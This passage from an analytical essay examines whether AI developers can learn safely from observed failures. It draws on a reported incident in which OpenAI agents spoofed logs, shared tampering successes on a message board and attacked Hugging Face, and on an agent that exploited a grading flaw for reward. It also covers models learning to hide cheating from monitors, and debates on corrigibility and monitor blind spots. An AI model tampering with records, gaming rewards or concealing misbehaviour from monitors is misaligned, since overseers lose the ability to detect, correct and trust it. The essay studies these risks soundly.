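Wijk and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that they probably did not miss anything much worse. They accept that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no sign in a transcript, but they think such tampering would be far more severe than the small tests they found. If agents had attempted it, the investigators would expect to have seen some cases of intermediate severity, and they saw none.

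The strength of this inference depends on how well the investigators searched. Suppose agents made five intermediate attempts on the way to hidden tampering. A search with a 50 per cent chance of detecting each attempt would miss all five only about 3 per cent of the time, but one with a 10 per cent chance would miss all five 59 per cent of the time. The investigators' automated search missed some known spoofs. The investigators saw no messages on the board announcing ambitious tampering, though they did not search thoroughly for them. Such messages would be likely if the tampering had happened, because the July agents readily advertised their successes to one another.

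The inference therefore seems sound for the period up to 13 July, but it may not hold in other cases. It assumes that agents need practice before they can carry out serious tampering. An agent that gains administrator rights over log storage may be able to delete entries without practising. Agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out successful edits from then on. The inference is also more reliable when many agents are involved. More than a thousand agents sharing their experiments will leave many failed attempts behind, while one capable agent that waits for a good opportunity may leave none.

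Investigators can also find some failures long after missing them, if the records survive. While investigating the July attack, OpenAI's staff reviewed old training runs, including one in which an agent was asked to recreate a software package. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent exploited a flaw in its testing interface to get the original package, copied it into its submission, and earned a high reward. Its chain of thought mentioned the possibility of "a grading integrity issue".

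### Failures that never enter the sample

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the best-known objection to relying on this process in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Most engineering works by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Wentworth argues that if AI causes a catastrophe, it will probably be because something has stopped this loop from working, and that seeing what goes wrong is the easiest step to disrupt.

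Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the programs fail silently. The dashboard looks better, but customers have the same problems or worse ones. He thinks that training a model on human approval has a similar effect, since it rewards the model wherever people overlook a fault. The model doesn't need to intend any deception for this to happen.

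A hypothetical example shows how such a fix can mislead a developer. A model fails 100 times a month and skilfully hides what it did in 20 of those cases. The developer notices 90 per cent of the other 80, clumsier failures and 10 per cent of the skilfully hidden ones.

| | Clumsy failures | Skilfully hidden failures | Failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 80 | 20 | 74 |
| After a fix that removes most clumsy failures | 8 | 20 | about 9 |
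| After a fix that also teaches the model to hide more | 8 | 40 | about 11 |

Before the fix, 72 of the 74 failures the developer studies are clumsy, so the skilful ones hardly influence the fix. After either fix, the number of failures the developer notices falls by 85 per cent or more. The true number drops from 100 to 28 in the middle row, a real improvement, but only to 48 in the bottom row, where the number of skilfully hidden failures has doubled. The developer can't tell from the count of noticed failures which of these happened.

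The bottom row is plausible, because OpenAI's experiments showed that a model penalised for suspicious reasoning can learn to keep cheating without writing about it. But a fix can instead remove a cause of misbehaviour, which gives the model no particular reason to hide anything. For example, OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during very long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer. By contrast, after July OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. This was sensible and helped staff find older cases of the same kinds, but it helps less with kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

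Wentworth also points out that people can miss a problem that nobody is hiding. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades to appear across a population, so laboratory tests could not reveal it. Similarly, OpenAI had evidence of its agents' message board weeks before the July attack. As far as anyone knows, that evidence was unaltered, but OpenAI did not understand its importance, so better logs would not have helped.

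One objection is that companies have always rewarded staff for hiding problems, and the world has survived. Wentworth replies that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology. Hidden problems often became public after a disaster, and people could recover from it.

### Could very careful iteration still work?

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) answers Wentworth directly. It considers whether developers could improve an AI step by step until it was fully corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. The AI in this scenario is about as clever as a very able person, runs as thousands of copies, and has learned to behave as if it were corrigible. Its reasoning is readable, specialists examine its internals, and its developers set traps to catch misbehaviour.

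The essay calls the attempt reckless and expects it to fail, but denies that anyone can know that it will. Its rough guesses are a 25 per cent chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the process, a 50 per cent chance that deception does, and a 70 per cent chance that confusion about the goal does. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 per cent

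The essay presents these figures as thinking aloud, and they mainly show how a believer in careful iteration can still be pessimistic.

Much of the disagreement is about what people can learn from behaviour. The essay suggests that experiments can show what an animal wants. If a beaver builds dams to stop the sound of running water, it should also try to build one over a loudspeaker that plays the sound. An imagined critic in the essay replies that a beaver doesn't know anyone is watching, whereas an AI might.

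Wentworth goes further in the comments, arguing that when people measure a substitute for something they can't observe directly, they usually misunderstand how the two are connected. They may not even know whether the result should make them more or less confident (in the earlier calculation, whether the likelihood ratio is above or below 1), so he thinks they should ignore it.

Wentworth's objection is more persuasive against inferring an AI's true goals from its behaviour than against inferring what it did to a customer table. If a model writes that it has searched its own reasoning for signs of scheming and found none, nobody knows how much more often an honest model would write that than a dishonest one. But an entry in a victim's database log has a well-understood cause, and investigators can work out who could have changed it. They therefore have good reason to think that the entry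 makes a deletion more likely, even if they can't say exactly how much.

### When abilities outrun investigators

An investigator who finds the right cause may still be too late if new systems change faster than people can learn to examine them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes this argument in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He accepts iterative deployment for current systems but expects moments when earlier precautions stop working. He thinks failures will probably become more dangerous at the same moments, because the same new abilities could cause both changes. In his view, iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

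OpenAI had already conceded part of this, writing that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The dispute is largely about what a developer should do when the evidence is unclear. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that the company's document favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Possible tampering makes such a standard much riskier. With t at 0.5, a clean log raises an undecided investigator's confidence in the system only from 50 to 64 per cent, but a developer that releases by default would treat that log as permission to release.

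The events of July somewhat support the worry about speed. The agents developed their spoofing methods in about two days, and the outside investigators discovered the results more than a month later, though they had most of the transcripts for only two days. AI also sped up the investigators' work, and better models should be better analysts. But investigators will benefit only if they can trust those models, and better models could also be better at tampering.

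After July, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that its safeguards had to stay ahead of its models' abilities, if necessary by slowing the models down. It delayed its largest training runs while it made changes. This brings OpenAI closer to meeting Mowshowitz's condition, but it still has to decide what evidence would make it slow down again.

### What each argument predicts

If early failures can teach developers what they need to know, AI systems should get better at tampering gradually, with many botched attempts. After a developer fixes the cause of a failure, that failure should become rarer in the records of customers and other companies as well as in the developer's own monitoring. Developers should also discover a growing share of incidents before the victims do.

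If the objectors are right, developers should count fewer cases while victims and outside researchers keep finding serious ones. Causes of tampering that a developer thought it had fixed should return in forms its monitors don't flag, and some methods should already be well developed when investigators first see them.

A fall in a developer's own count or a long series of clumsy cases would fit either prediction, so neither can settle the dispute. A better test is to regularly check developers' monitoring against records that their models could not reach. If the monitoring and the records keep agreeing as models improve, the case for learning from failures gets stronger. If the records keep revealing incidents that the monitoring missed, the objectors are probably right.

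The events of July gave each side some support. The known tampering was crude and left traces, as the defenders would expect, but Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day its staff connected their own agents to the attack. In it, OpenAI reported seeing no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That statement covered only one model's internal use and may well be true. But for most of those weeks, OpenAI could have said the same about the agents that were attacking Hugging Face, because it had not yet connected them to the attack.

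Future incidents may be harder to use as a test. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. People can run open-source models on their own machines, so there may be no developer transcripts to compare with the victim's logs.
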